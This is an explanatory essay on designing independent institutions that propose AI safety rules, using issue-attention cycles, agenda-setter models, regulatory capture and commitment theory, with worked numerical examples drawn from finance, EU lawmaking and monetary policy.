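# How to design independent bodies that propose AI safety rules

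## What an independent proposing body is, and the problem it is meant to solve

An independent proposing body is an institution whose main task is to draft rules for someone else to approve. The approver may be a legislature, a minister, a council of states or a supervising agency. The best-known proposing body is the European Commission, which drafts the laws of the European Union. Committees that advise governments on climate targets and boards that investigate air crashes do similar work with weaker powers. A proposing body is independent when politicians and firms cannot easily punish it for what it proposes. In AI, its rules would mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The rules might specify how developers must test these models before release or which accidents they must report.

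Ministers and legislators propose most rules themselves. The case for a separate body is that support for safety rules rises after an alarm and falls some months or years later, while the danger may stay the same or grow. A body that kept drafting rules after support fell could, in principle, keep them matched to the danger.

### The issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, gave the standard description of this pattern, which he called the issue-attention cycle and divided into five stages. In the first, a problem exists and is often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become confident that the country can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.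 Interest declines in the fourth stage as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem because it feels threatening, and others get bored. By then, people are usually turning to a new issue. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. They tend to hurt a minority (usually under 15 per cent of the population), to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to lack lasting excitement. Risks from advanced AI fit the first two conditions reasonably well, since few people have suffered from them yet and both users and firms gain from the technology. It is less clear whether they fit the third, because AI keeps making the news.

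He drew all this from his impressions of American politics, with the environment as his main case, and didn't measure anything. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, counted the recorded foundings, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982, 2,071 events in all, by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they compared activity before and after the peak, it averaged 66 per cent higher afterwards. They reasoned that the first surge of interest leaves behind agencies and programmes that do not "automatically self-destruct" when interest declines.

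This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to found a proposing body during a period of alarm, but it should be discounted somewhat. The count includes abolitions as well as foundings, so a high figure can mean that a later government was undoing an earlier one's work. Environmental policy, the issue Downs wrote about, peaked in the 1970s, too close to the end of the data for any comparison. An agency can also survive for decades while doing very little.

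Peters and Hogwood also compared the peaks in organisational activity with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. In eleven of twelve policy areas, activity peaked in the same decade as public concern or in the decade after. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, likewise describe American policy as long periods of stability and little public attention, broken by sudden bursts of change. The designers of a new body therefore probably have to settle its powers during a burst of change, for use in the long stable period that follows.

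Public attention to a problem fades before support for addressing it does. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern*, a review of a decade of American polls, found that pollution had largely disappeared from the "biggest" problems people named unprompted, while support for environmental protection lasted. People who still favour a rule but no longer think about it may not notice when an agency lets it lapse.

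A danger does not always shrink when public attention fades. In finance, a law faculty blog post from the University of Oxford (2020) reported that global SRISK, a measure of risk to the financial system as a whole, was higher than in 2008, though it left open the wider question of whether the system had become safer. News coverage can also become more alarming as a danger recedes. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of press coverage of a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, found that the tone of the news kept darkening into June as new cases fell, apparently because it followed the cumulative death toll. A body that only ever proposed stricter rules would serve the public badly in a case like that.

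### Why support falls

Public attention fades when news coverage does. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), observed that coverage surges after a mass shooting and then declines unless new events draw journalists back. News about AI has followed a similar pattern. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), which covers Sweden, cites research that found spikes in coverage around breakthroughs and policy debates. Governments founded the first AI safety institutes in 2023, during one such spike, and political interest has since fallen and returned.

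Governments also change. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) compared the United States with Europe after the 2008 financial crisis. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation, in 2010, but from 2012 onward nearly all movement in the United States was towards deregulation. Europe reformed more slowly and undid less. Coffee tentatively suggests that this is because a single party can control Congress and dismantle what its rival enacted, whereas no single election can change the attitudes of the European Commission. Two cases cannot prove this, and a change of government cannot fully explain the American retreat, because it began under the president who had signed Dodd-Frank.

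The remaining cause is lobbying. A few firms bear most of the cost of a safety rule and each has much at stake, while the benefits are spread over many people who each gain little. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action*, on which Coffee relies, predicts that the small organised group will usually win such contests. Coffee's earlier article, *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), explains why it sometimes loses. A crisis makes it worthwhile for ambitious politicians to organise the public and pass a reform. Once the crisis subsides, the organised groups regain their influence, and the reform is implemented half-heartedly, enforced weakly and eventually repealed in part. Coffee calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He also calls the risk of a general financial collapse a "political orphan". Even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks, because curbing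 that risk may also mean less lending and fewer jobs.

Bankers' bonuses are his clearest case. Section 956 of Dodd-Frank told financial regulators to curb pay that encouraged excessive risk-taking. Their 2011 draft would have delayed part of senior executives' bonuses at the larger banks, but it let each bank's board decide which other employees, such as traders, the rule would cover. The industry still objected, and the regulators never adopted the draft. A new version, tougher in some respects and softer in others, circulated in 2016, but they did not adopt that either. The project stopped after the change of government in 2017. The regulators had the legal power to write this rule and an instruction from Congress to use it, but the fallback, the policy that applies if no proposal goes through, did not help them. It was the existing bonus system, which the banks could keep just by delaying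 the rule.

Weakening a rule is sometimes a correction, however. Coffee partly agrees with critics who say that laws passed after crashes are invariably flawed and that legislators should avoid them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after earlier scandals, led to audits of internal controls that cost smaller companies too much, and Congress and the regulators soon cut the requirement back. Dodd-Frank applied its strictest supervision to banks with more than $50 billion in assets, a threshold he thinks was probably too low. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018, which may be too high, since Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the crisis, would have fallen between the two thresholds. Coffee replies to the critics that flaws in reform laws usually disappear quickly in the second half of the cycle, while the underlying risk does not. That seems right for finance.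 Even so, a proposing body should be able to recommend loosening a rule, and anyone judging its record should count those proposals too.

A rule can also weaken through drift, which happens when the technology it governs changes but the rule doesn't. Suppose a law covers AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, the law covers less of the danger each year, even without lobbying. Somebody has to propose new rules, because defending old ones against repeal doesn't fix this problem.

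### The range of powers

Proposing bodies hold very different powers, and the differences matter most when the approver does nothing.

The weakest power a proposing body can have is the power to advise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, can only advise. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of models for new AI bodies, quotes the panel's motto that its work is "never policy-prescriptive". Governments may ignore the panel's reports without responding. A duty to respond gives a body slightly more power, because the approver must by law accept a recommendation or give public reasons for refusing it. The US Secretary of Transportation must respond in this way to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes.

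A right of initiative is the legal right to put forward a proposal. It is shared if others may do so too, as when both ministers and ordinary members can introduce bills in a parliament, and exclusive if nobody else may. The European Commission has an exclusive right over most EU legislation. An exclusive right gives its holder agenda-setting power, which is the influence over outcomes that comes from choosing which proposals reach a vote. The holder can also act as a gatekeeper by declining to propose a change, which keeps an existing rule in place or a new one off the agenda. If the body that approves proposals loses interest, the holder can still prevent a repeal but cannot get anything new passed. An exclusive right therefore protects existing rules well against lobbyists who want them repealed, but does almost nothing to stop those rules from becoming outdated as circumstances change.

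When proposals take effect unless rejected, inattention helps the proposing body, because the approver must find the time and the votes to stop them. The commissions that drew up lists of US military bases to close used a procedure like this. *Agency Hygiene* (Bagley, 2010) suggests one for a new body inside the US executive branch that would investigate how industries gain control of their regulators. The executive would have to carry out the body's recommendations unless Congress formally objected.

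Other agencies make binding rules without needing another body's approval, but a court may still strike those rules down. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, made a rule that gave shareholders a way to nominate company directors. The Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large companies, sued, and in 2011 a federal court struck the rule down because the SEC had not adequately analysed the rule's costs and benefits.

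Enforcement, finally, is the power to check whether firms comply and to punish those that do not. The SEC also has this power, but Coffee reports that under President Trump it turned to retail cases and sued few public companies. Some bodies combine several powers. A self-regulatory organisation, for example, is funded by its industry and writes and enforces rules for its members under a public supervisor.

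### Insulation, and from whom

The more a body can do, the more reason governments and firms have to control it. Insulation means legal and financial arrangements that make it harder for them to punish the body for what it proposes. Common arrangements include fixed terms for its leaders, limits on dismissing them, and a budget that does not depend on a yearly vote. One purpose is to prevent capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates.

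Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, wrote that how to make an agency independent depends on what it should be independent from. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, found that this question had been largely ignored in American administrative law. Her concern was one-sided pressure from interest groups, and a rule that stops a president from dismissing an agency's head does little to reduce that pressure.

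An international body faces pressure from its member governments, separate from any pressure from firms. Members typically appoint its leaders and fund it, and they can threaten to leave. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, expects institutions that coordinate AI policy among states to amplify only the interests their members share, with the better-resourced efforts likely to dominate the shared position. She also warns that the founders may gain a lasting advantage, because institutions are hard to change once they exist. In a national body, the corresponding pressure comes from ministers and legislators.

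Firms have other ways to influence the body. They hold technical information it needs, they can offer its staff better-paid jobs, and they can sue. Protecting the body from one kind of pressure may expose it to the other. For example, a levy on AI developers would spare it yearly budget arguments with a finance ministry but make it dependent on the developers' money. Governments and firms can also exert pressure together, when a government takes up the demands of its own large companies. A wide membership may help here. Coffee points out that lobbyists who win over the French or German leader have still not captured the European Union.

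A statute can make a body formally independent, but only conduct shows whether it is independent in practice, and that practical independence can be lost quickly. Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau inside the Federal Reserve System but independent of the Federal Reserve's board. President Trump later put Mick Mulvaney, who had once called the bureau a "sick, sad joke", in charge of it. Mulvaney dismissed its advisory committee after the members complained that he would not meet them.

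### Kinds of evidence

Most of the evidence on these designs comes from fields other than AI, such as banking, air safety and European lawmaking. Formal models can show what follows from a given power if everyone acts on the assumed preferences, but not whether real officials act that way. Experiments can isolate the effect of a single rule, but their participants usually have little at stake. Statistical comparisons cover many real agencies, though countries that insulate their agencies tend to differ in other ways too. A case study can trace how one body won or lost a fight, but not how often that happens, and a court ruling settles only what one legal system allows. The record of the AI safety institutes is directly relevant but begins only in 2023, and the designs proposed in 2026 have no record. *International AI Institutions* cautions that proposals modelled on organisations founded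 decades ago may underestimate how much global governance has changed since. AI also changes faster than banking or aviation, so a design that worked well in those fields may have faced much less change than an AI body would.

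## Formal models of the power to propose

A body with an exclusive right of initiative decides what its approver votes on, but the approver can still refuse. How much power the right gives therefore depends on what happens after a refusal. Most formal work on this question builds on Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), which deals with local votes on public spending in the United States. In Oregon, for example, if residents rejected the school board's proposed budget, the district's budget reverted to an amount based on its 1916 spending, raised by 6 per cent a year. In many districts that amount was zero.

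Romer and Rosenthal called whoever writes the proposal the setter. They assumed that the setter wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps from a sincere belief in the value of the service. Even if most residents want a moderate budget, they can only choose between the setter's figure and the fallback. If the fallback would close the schools, they will accept a figure well above the one they want.

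### The setter model

The same reasoning applies to safety rules. Let the strictness of a rule run from 0, which means no rule at all, to 100. The approver's ideal strictness is m, the proposing body's ideal is s, and the fallback is q. Suppose also that preferences are symmetric, so that the approver dislikes a rule 10 points too strict exactly as much as a rule 10 points too lax. It will then accept a proposal x if x is no further from m than q is:

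|x − m| ≤ |q − m|

When q lies below m, the approver will accept any proposal from q up to 2m − q, which is as far above m as q is below it. A body that wants stricter rules than the approver does will propose its own ideal, s, if that falls within this range, and 2m − q otherwise.

Suppose a safety-minded body's ideal is s = 90, the existing rule is weak at q = 20, and the approver's ideal is m = 50. The highest acceptable proposal is 2 × 50 − 20 = 80, so the body proposes 80 and the approver accepts. Both 80 and 20 are 30 points from the approver's ideal, so only the body benefits from the change. If anyone could make a proposal, somebody would have proposed 50 and won.

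The approver can be one minister or a whole legislature. If a legislature decides by simple majority and its members' preferences are symmetric, the median member, who has as many colleagues on the stricter side as on the laxer side, decides the outcome. Romer and Rosenthal did not assume symmetry. In their example, three voters consider a plan to replace a bridge, and the voter whose support the setter needs changes several times as the condition of the old bridge improves. Their main result, which holds without symmetry, is that when the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces what the setter can get and usually increases it.

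They also assumed a single vote, full turnout, no vote trading, and a setter who knows everyone's preferences. Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (1990) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Its numbers are useful for comparing procedures, but not for forecasting how strict a real rule would be.

### What happens when support falls

Suppose the alarm passes before the body has proposed anything, and the approver's ideal drops from 50 to 30. With the fallback still at 20, the strictest rule the body can get drops from 80 to 2 × 30 − 20 = 40. Under a shared right of initiative, the outcome would have dropped only from 50 to 30. An exclusive right gives a stricter rule at either level of support, but it makes new rules more sensitive to changes in support, because the limit 2m − q moves two points for every point that m moves.

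Now suppose that the body acted in time and a rule of 80 already stands when the approver's ideal falls to 30. That rule is now the fallback, so q = 80. The approver would accept a much laxer rule but nothing above 80, and the body does not want anything below 80. The body therefore proposes nothing, and the rule stays at 80. Romer and Rosenthal show that, in general, once the fallback is at or above what the median voter wants, the setter can do no better than leave it in place. Under a shared right to propose, somebody would propose 30 and win.

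An exclusive right to propose therefore protects old rules better than it produces new ones. The same body, facing the same unenthusiastic approver, ends up with 80 if it acted during the alarm and 40 if it waited. This protection might have helped preserve the Dodd-Frank financial regulations, which Congress was able to loosen in 2018 because it could write and pass its own bill. If only an independent body could have proposed the change, Congress would have needed that body's cooperation.

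Whether this protection is desirable depends on why m fell. The approver may have lost interest or given in to lobbyists, in which case the standing rule keeps the public safer than it would otherwise be. But the approver may also have learned that the danger was smaller than it first seemed, or that the rule did more harm than good. The arithmetic is the same in each case, so the body can also block a correction. Members who also changed their minds would propose the correction themselves, so the value of the protection depends heavily on whether members respond to evidence.

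### Drift and expiry

Drift removes most of the protection. Suppose the text of the rule of 80 does not change, but developers find ways around it until it has the effect that a rule of 30 once had. The fallback is now q = 30. If the approver's ideal is also 30, the approver will accept nothing stricter, so the body still has its exclusive right to propose but gains nothing from using it. If the approver's ideal had stayed at 50, the body could have restored the rule to 2 × 50 − 30 = 70, so drift does the most damage when the approver's support has also fallen.

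If the rule continues to weaken, the body regains some power. Once the rule's effect falls to 10, an approver with an ideal of 30 would accept a rule with an effect of 50. A calculating body might therefore let a rule decay before trying to repair it, leaving the public poorly protected in the meantime.

A rule that expires unless the approver renews it gives the body more leverage. If the rule lapses, q = 0, and an approver with an ideal of 30 will accept anything up to 60 to avoid having no rule. Romer and Rosenthal saw this effect in a 1976 bill in Congress that would have made federal programmes expire unless Congress renewed them, with a review from scratch at least every five years. Its supporters expected it to eliminate outdated programmes. Going beyond their formal results, Romer and Rosenthal suggested that it might instead strengthen the agencies that proposed the budgets, because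 committees overloaded with reviews would have little time to work out alternatives, and for many programmes a majority could not accept a budget of zero. They concluded that a fallback above zero would control spending on important programmes more effectively.

What the critics of agency spending feared could be an advantage for a safety body, but it has a drawback. A permanent rule of 80 stays at 80 if it does not drift, whereas one that expires comes back at 60. In the example, expiry is therefore better only if the rule would otherwise have drifted below 60. AI rules might well drift that far within a few years, though the model does not predict how quickly. Expiry also leaves the rule exposed if the approver's interest collapses, since an approver with an ideal of 5 would renew it at no more than 10. And expiry gives the body no leverage if the approver can extend the old rule for a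 year by itself whenever the deadline approaches.

### Amendment and rejection

So far the approver has had to accept or reject the proposal as written. If it can amend the text freely, it will change any proposal to its own ideal, and the outcome is 50 when m = 50 and 30 when m = 30. The body's preferences then affect whether there is a new rule, but not its content. With a rule of 80 in place and an approver at 30, the body knows that the approver will change any proposal to 30, so it proposes nothing. It may even leave a known error in the rule uncorrected, because a bill to fix the error would let the approver rewrite everything else.

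Other procedures make a proposal hard to stop. Suppose that a proposal takes effect unless two-thirds of a legislature vote to reject it, and that the existing rule is 20. If the members are ordered from the one who wants the laxest rule to the one who wants the strictest, the median member wants 30 and the member two-thirds of the way along wants 50. A proposal of 80 is just acceptable to the member who wants 50, because 80 and 20 are both 30 points away. Everyone who wants a rule stricter than 50 prefers the proposal, so the opponents fall short of two-thirds and 80 takes effect. If a simple majority could reject the proposal, the body could get no more than 40.

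This procedure is even stronger when members are inattentive. If rejection requires two-thirds of all members, not just those who vote, a member who stays away helps the proposal as much as one who supports it. But the procedure would also help a body that wanted to weaken a rule, because opponents of the change would need the same two-thirds to block it.

### Who sits on the body

All these results change if firms capture the body. Suppose that its ideal falls to s = 10, while the existing rule is 20 and the approver wants 50. The approver would accept anything from 20 to 80, but the body prefers 20 to any stricter rule, so it proposes nothing and the rule stays at 20. Replacing a safety-minded body with a captured one therefore changes the outcome from 80 to 20. Under a shared right to propose, the outcome would be 50 whoever sat on the body.

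A captured body can do even more harm where a strict rule already exists. If that rule is 80 and the approver's ideal is 30, the approver will accept anything from 0 to 80, because even 0, which means no rule, is closer to 30 than 80 is. The captured body proposes 10, and the approver accepts it despite preferring 30. An exclusive right to propose protects an existing rule only while the people who hold that right want to keep the rule.

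The table gives the strictness that results in each of these situations when the approver cannot amend and decides by simple majority.

| Situation | Fallback (q) | Approver's ideal (m) | Safety-minded body (s = 90) | Captured body (s = 10) | Anyone may propose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rule, high support | 20 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Weak rule, low support | 20 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Strict rule stands, low support | 80 | 30 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
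| Strict rule has drifted, low support | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Rule expires, low support | 0 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Appointments therefore matter much more under an exclusive right than under a shared one, so firms and governments have more reason to fight over them. Founders who worry about this could appoint people who share the approver's view at the time of appointment. In the first row, a body with s = 50 would propose 50, and the approver would accept. If the approver's ideal later fell to 30, the body would keep the rule at 50. Such appointments give up the extra strictness that a more zealous body could extract, but they preserve what the approver wanted when it was paying attention, which is easier to defend in a democracy.

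### Several approvers

Many proposals need the consent of more than one institution. Suppose a parliament with an ideal of 50 and a council of states with an ideal of 30 must both agree, and the existing rule is 20. The parliament would accept up to 80 but the council only up to 40, so the less enthusiastic approver limits the body to 40. If the existing rule is between 30 and 50, the two approvers cannot agree on any change, since the parliament wants a stricter rule and the council wants a laxer one. Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval.

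A safety-minded body with an exclusive right to propose widens this range to 30 through 90. Existing rules between 50 and 90 are now stuck too, because both approvers would like to loosen them but the body will not propose it. In *Legislative Activity and Gridlock in the European Union*, Crombez and Hix argue that the amount of legislation the EU passes depends on the width of this range. They expect less legislation when member states must agree unanimously than when a qualified majority (a large majority, but not all of them) is enough, and their data supported these predictions. Adding an approver therefore makes it harder for a proposing body to get new rules passed, but it also helps protect existing ones.

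A proposer's power also depends on how hard it is for the approvers to amend a proposal. The political scientist George Tsebelis pointed out in 1994 that under a former EU procedure, the member states could accept certain proposals by qualified majority but could change them only unanimously. He called the European Parliament a "conditional agenda setter" because it could make such proposals if the Commission agreed to them. Crombez's *Legislative Procedures in the European Community* (1996) models the consequences for the Commission, giving each country its own ideal policy. As in Romer and Rosenthal, a country accepts a proposal if it is no further from the country's ideal than the existing policy is. But the Commission must also avoid proposing something that every country would rather change.

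The running example shows how much this weakens the body. Suppose the existing rule is 20, the strictest country wants 70, and the body needs the vote of a country whose ideal is 50. That country would accept 80, but all the countries would prefer 70 and could unanimously amend the proposal. The body does best to propose 70, which the countries would not unanimously agree to change. The outcome is 80 if the countries cannot amend, 70 if they can amend only unanimously, and 50 if the country at 50 and its allies can amend freely. Requiring unanimity for amendments preserves most of the body's advantage while preventing it from going beyond what the strictest country wants.

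The proposer's advantage shrinks again if the approvers can write their own text. Crombez (1999), in *Institutional Reform and Codecision in the European Union*, compared two versions of the procedure in which the European Parliament and the member states decide together. For the older version, he worked out what the Commission could successfully propose, and for the newer one, what the Parliament and the member states could pass as a joint text. If approvers can agree on a joint text without the proposer's consent, the proposer still writes the first draft, but the approvers can replace it with one based on their own preferences.

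### What the body does not know about the approver

Real bodies have to guess what their approver will accept. Suppose the existing rule is 20 and the body thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the approver's ideal is 50 and a 60 per cent chance that it is 30. A proposal of 40 will pass in either case. A proposal of 80 will pass only if the ideal is 50, and otherwise the rule stays at 20.

If the body measures its loss by the distance from its ideal of 90, the cautious proposal gives a certain loss of 50. The bold proposal of 80 gives a loss of 10 with a probability of 0.4 and 70 with a probability of 0.6, which averages 46. The body should therefore propose 80, even though the proposal will probably be rejected. So a record of rejected proposals doesn't prove that a body misjudged its politics, and a record of accepted ones may only mean that it asked for very little. A body would be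 more cautious if it gave disproportionate weight to large losses, or if its existing rule was about to expire, because a rejected proposal would then leave no rule at all.

The body may do better by offering a choice. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, by Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, shows that when a proposer does not know what the other side wants, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer is typically not its best option. In the example, the body could let the approver choose between two drafts, one of 40 and one of 60. An approver at 30 takes 40. An approver at 50 is equally far from both, so a tiny concession is enough to make it choose the stricter draft. The body's average loss is then about 42, less than under either single proposal. The approver does no worse than under the bold proposal, and it does considerably better if its ideal is 50, because the rule is 60 instead of 80. A safety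 body that publishes a strict and a moderate version of a rule might therefore get more of what it wants than one that insists on a single text.

Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended their model to uncertain turnout and to setters who can exploit a series of votes. A body could propose 80 first and return with 40 if that fails, but this works only if the approver does not expect the second offer. An approver at 50 who expects an offer of 40 next will refuse 80, since 40 is much closer to its ideal. The body would have to come down to 60 to win approval in the first round.

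Repeated proposals are far more powerful when there are several issues and several voters. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the policy left in place by the last vote. Although the voters look ahead and the setter cannot commit to future proposals, she obtains her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial policy. This requires a condition on preferences called manipulability, which holds when policies can differ in many ways, as when voters divide a budget.

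If proposals differ only in strictness, the body cannot keep gaining ground by proposing again. Once a rule of 80 is in place, an approver who prefers 50 will reject 90 however often the body proposes it. With several issues, the body could win a majority for stricter testing by giving up something on incident reporting, then win back the reporting with a different majority. A single minister with the power of approval could not be led to a worse outcome this way, because the minister would have to agree to every step and could refuse any series of changes that left matters worse. This is therefore a risk of letting an unelected body put repeated proposals to a legislature under a strict ban on amendments. Limiting how often the body may reopen a subject would reduce the risk but also slow its response to drift.

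### What the approver does not know about the rule

The approver may know what it wants but not what a technical rule would do. Crombez, Huysmans and Van Gestel model this problem for the European Commission in *Choosing an Influential Agenda Setter*. In their model the outcome is x = ℓ + ω, where ℓ is the law and ω is a random amount between 0 and 1 that only the Commission knows. The member states and the Parliament care about the outcome rather than the text of the law, so they try to infer ω from the Commission's proposal. But they know that a Commission with different aims has a reason to mislead them.

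The approvers with decisive votes give up the existing policy only if the Commission's preferences are close enough to theirs for them to trust it. The member states may therefore want a Commission closer to the Parliament when the Parliament's consent becomes important, because a distrustful Parliament would block proposals that the member states like.

In the basic setter model, a body loses no influence by preferring stricter rules than the approver would accept. With q = 20 and m = 50, a body with an ideal of 80 and one with an ideal of 100 both get 80. But if the approver depends on the body for information, the body with an ideal of 100 may fail to get any rule approved, because the approver suspects that whatever it proposes is stricter than it looks. A body for AI would probably face this problem acutely, since few legislators can judge for themselves how burdensome a test of a frontier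 model would be. Independent experts whom the approver trusts could check the body's claims, which would let a stricter body keep some of its influence.

### Does anyone really have the power to keep the gate shut?

Much of the protection for old rules depends on gatekeeping, but Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel (2005), in *Gatekeeping*, doubt that it is common or sensible. They compare it with an ordinary veto, which an actor uses only after seeing what the others have decided. Compared with this veto, gatekeeping can leave some participants worse off and none better off.

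To see why, take a moderate body with an ideal of 60, a standing rule of 80 and an approver with an ideal of 30 that can amend freely. The body would like a somewhat laxer rule, but it knows that the approver would amend any proposal down to 30, which is further from 60 than 80 is. It therefore uses its gatekeeping power to block any change. If it had a veto instead, the body could let the approver act, then reject the result if it was too lax. The approver would then offer something just above 40, which both would prefer to 80. It is hard to see why a legislature that chooses its own procedures would prefer gatekeeping to a veto. When Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel surveyed real institutions, they found that written gatekeeping rights were rare or nonexistent.

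This is a serious objection to a design that combines a locked agenda with free amendment. It is weaker against a body whose proposals the approver cannot amend, because that body can make the compromise itself. In the same example, it would propose 60 and the approver would accept. A designer who wants to protect old rules without the deadlock could also let anyone propose changes and give the body a veto over them. A safety-minded body with an ideal of 90 could still keep a rule of 80 by rejecting anything laxer.

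Gatekeeping may also be more common than the few written rights to it suggest, because a body can hold that power in practice if nobody else has the staff to draft a workable rule. Romer and Rosenthal described the setter's power as a monopoly protected by barriers to entry, and left open whether competition to make proposals would remove it entirely. In AI the barriers may be high, because few people outside the developers understand frontier models well. But the developers can draft rules too, so a safety body that relied on unwritten power would lose it to them first.

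A legislature might also choose to leave some gatekeeping power with an expert committee, because a committee that can block bills has more reason to share what it knows. It can do this by making it difficult, but not impossible, to take a bill away from the committee. This arrangement suits a legislature that values the information, but it would probably not last once the legislature lost interest in the subject or came to resent the rule.

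If an ordinary majority is enough to abolish the body's exclusive right to propose, an approver at 30 can abolish it first and then replace the rule of 80 with one of 30. The right would then protect a rule only against approvers unwilling to pass two bills. To protect the rule against determined opponents, the founders would have to put the right in a document that an ordinary majority cannot amend, as the European Union's members did by writing the Commission's right into a treaty.

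## Formal models of insulation and capture

An exclusive right to propose rules protects old rules for long only if later majorities find that right hard to abolish. Making it hard to abolish also limits the freedom of the government that creates it, so the government's reasons for agreeing are not obvious. It may expect to be tempted to abandon a good policy and want to make that difficult, or it may expect to lose power and want to protect its policies from its opponents.

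### Binding oneself

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government which always takes the best action available at the time can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. This can happen even if the government's goals never change and it knows exactly what its actions will do, because people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do later. In one example, it would be best for society if nobody built houses on a flood plain. But once houses stand there, the government's best option is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. People know this, so unless a law forbids it, they build on the plain and the government pays for the dams and levees.

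Their main application was inflation. They assumed that unemployment, u, follows

u = u* + λ(expected inflation − actual inflation)

where u* is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. A government can push unemployment below u* only by causing more inflation than people expect. Once people realise that it will try, they expect the inflation, and the country ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment. A government that had to keep prices stable would do better.

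Safety rules can run into the same problem. Suppose a government announces that, starting in two years, developers may not release a frontier model without a certain safeguard. Preparing the safeguard in advance costs developers 10, and the safeguard is worth 20 to the public. If developers have not prepared by the deadline, enforcing the rule holds back their products at a cost of 30. The government would then lose more than it gained by enforcing it, so it would grant an extension. Developers foresee this and don't prepare. Society gets nothing, although it would have gained a net 10 if developers had believed in the deadline.

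Kydland and Prescott stressed that this problem arises even though the government in their model takes the whole future into account. Real governments are often short-sighted as well, which matters for safety rules because their costs come now and their benefits later. Suppose a rule would cost 6 in the year it starts and bring benefits of 10 in later years. Suppose also that a government facing an election counts everything after the current year at half its value. Starting the rule now looks like a loss (5 − 6 = −1), but starting it next year looks like a gain (5 − 3 = 2). Next year, the same calculation leads to another delay. As it judges things now, the government would therefore gain from handing next year's decision to a body it could not overrule.

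### A body more cautious than the public

If an independent body alone could propose extending the deadline, the government's temptation to extend it would matter less, though the government could still fail to enforce the rule. But a body with the same priorities as the government would propose the extension itself. Rogoff (1985) addressed the equivalent problem in monetary policy in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*. He showed that society can sometimes do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about stable inflation, relative to employment, than society does.

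In the example, suppose the body multiplies the value of safety by a weight, w. It will refuse the extension if 20w is more than 30, which means w must be above 1.5. Developers then believe the deadline will hold and prepare for it, so the body does not have to hold back their products.

Rogoff found that the ideal banker's weight on inflation is large but finite, because a banker who cared only about inflation would let employment vary too much after large supply shocks. An AI body could also be too rigid. Suppose developers have prepared, but an unexpected shortage of qualified testers raises the cost of keeping the deadline to 50. The benefit is still 20, so a delay would be better for society. A body with w = 1.6 would delay, because it values the benefit at 32. A body with w = 3 would value it at 60 and insist on the deadline, leaving society worse off by 30. The founders should therefore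 look for members who are somewhat more cautious than the public, but not for the most cautious people they can find.

*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* offers an alternative to appointing an unusually cautious central banker. The government sets the bank's inflation target below the rate the government wants, by the amount the bank would otherwise overshoot. In the simplest version of the model, this removes the excess inflation without making employment more variable. A legislature could similarly give a safety body a risk limit slightly stricter than the one it wants, and appoint people with ordinary priorities. Compliance would be much harder to check than with an inflation target, because nobody can yet measure the risk from a frontier model nearly as precisely as inflation.

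### Binding one's successors

The political scientist Terry Moe argued that groups insulate agencies because of political uncertainty (summarised in de Figueiredo, 2001, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*). In his account, a group that creates an agency knows that its opponents may later control the agency, so it writes detailed laws, limits political oversight, and hires professionals who will defend their own autonomy. These protections also make the agency less effective, so the group accepts a design it would never choose on technical grounds.

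Opponents usually get a say in the design too. According to Wikisum's student notes on Moe's 1989 chapter, they ask for procedures that let them appeal and delay decisions, and for ways for politicians to interfere. Moe thought this happened to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. In his account, unions worried about the future and gave the agency awkward mechanisms to force it to act, while business got a fragmented structure in the compromise.

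De Figueiredo turned the theory into a game between two groups that alternate in power. The first time a group holds power, it may insulate its programme, which then survives permanently but delivers only a fraction, α, of its normal value. In a simplified version, an unprotected programme lasts only while its creators are in power, so a group that expects to govern for a fraction p of the time should insulate if α is greater than p. If α is 0.6, a group that expects to govern 30 per cent of the time will insulate, but one that expects to govern 70 per cent will not. Evenly matched groups will both insulate if α is above one half, and neither will if it is below. They may also leave each other's uninsulated programmes alone, because each fears retaliation.

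American tariff policy illustrates the weaker group's position. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress in eighteen of the thirty Congresses from 1871 to 1931, and Democrats in only five. Republicans repeatedly reversed the tariff cuts that Democrats made during their short periods in power. When Democrats returned to power, they tried to make their cuts last by passing a 1934 law that gave the president control over tariffs.

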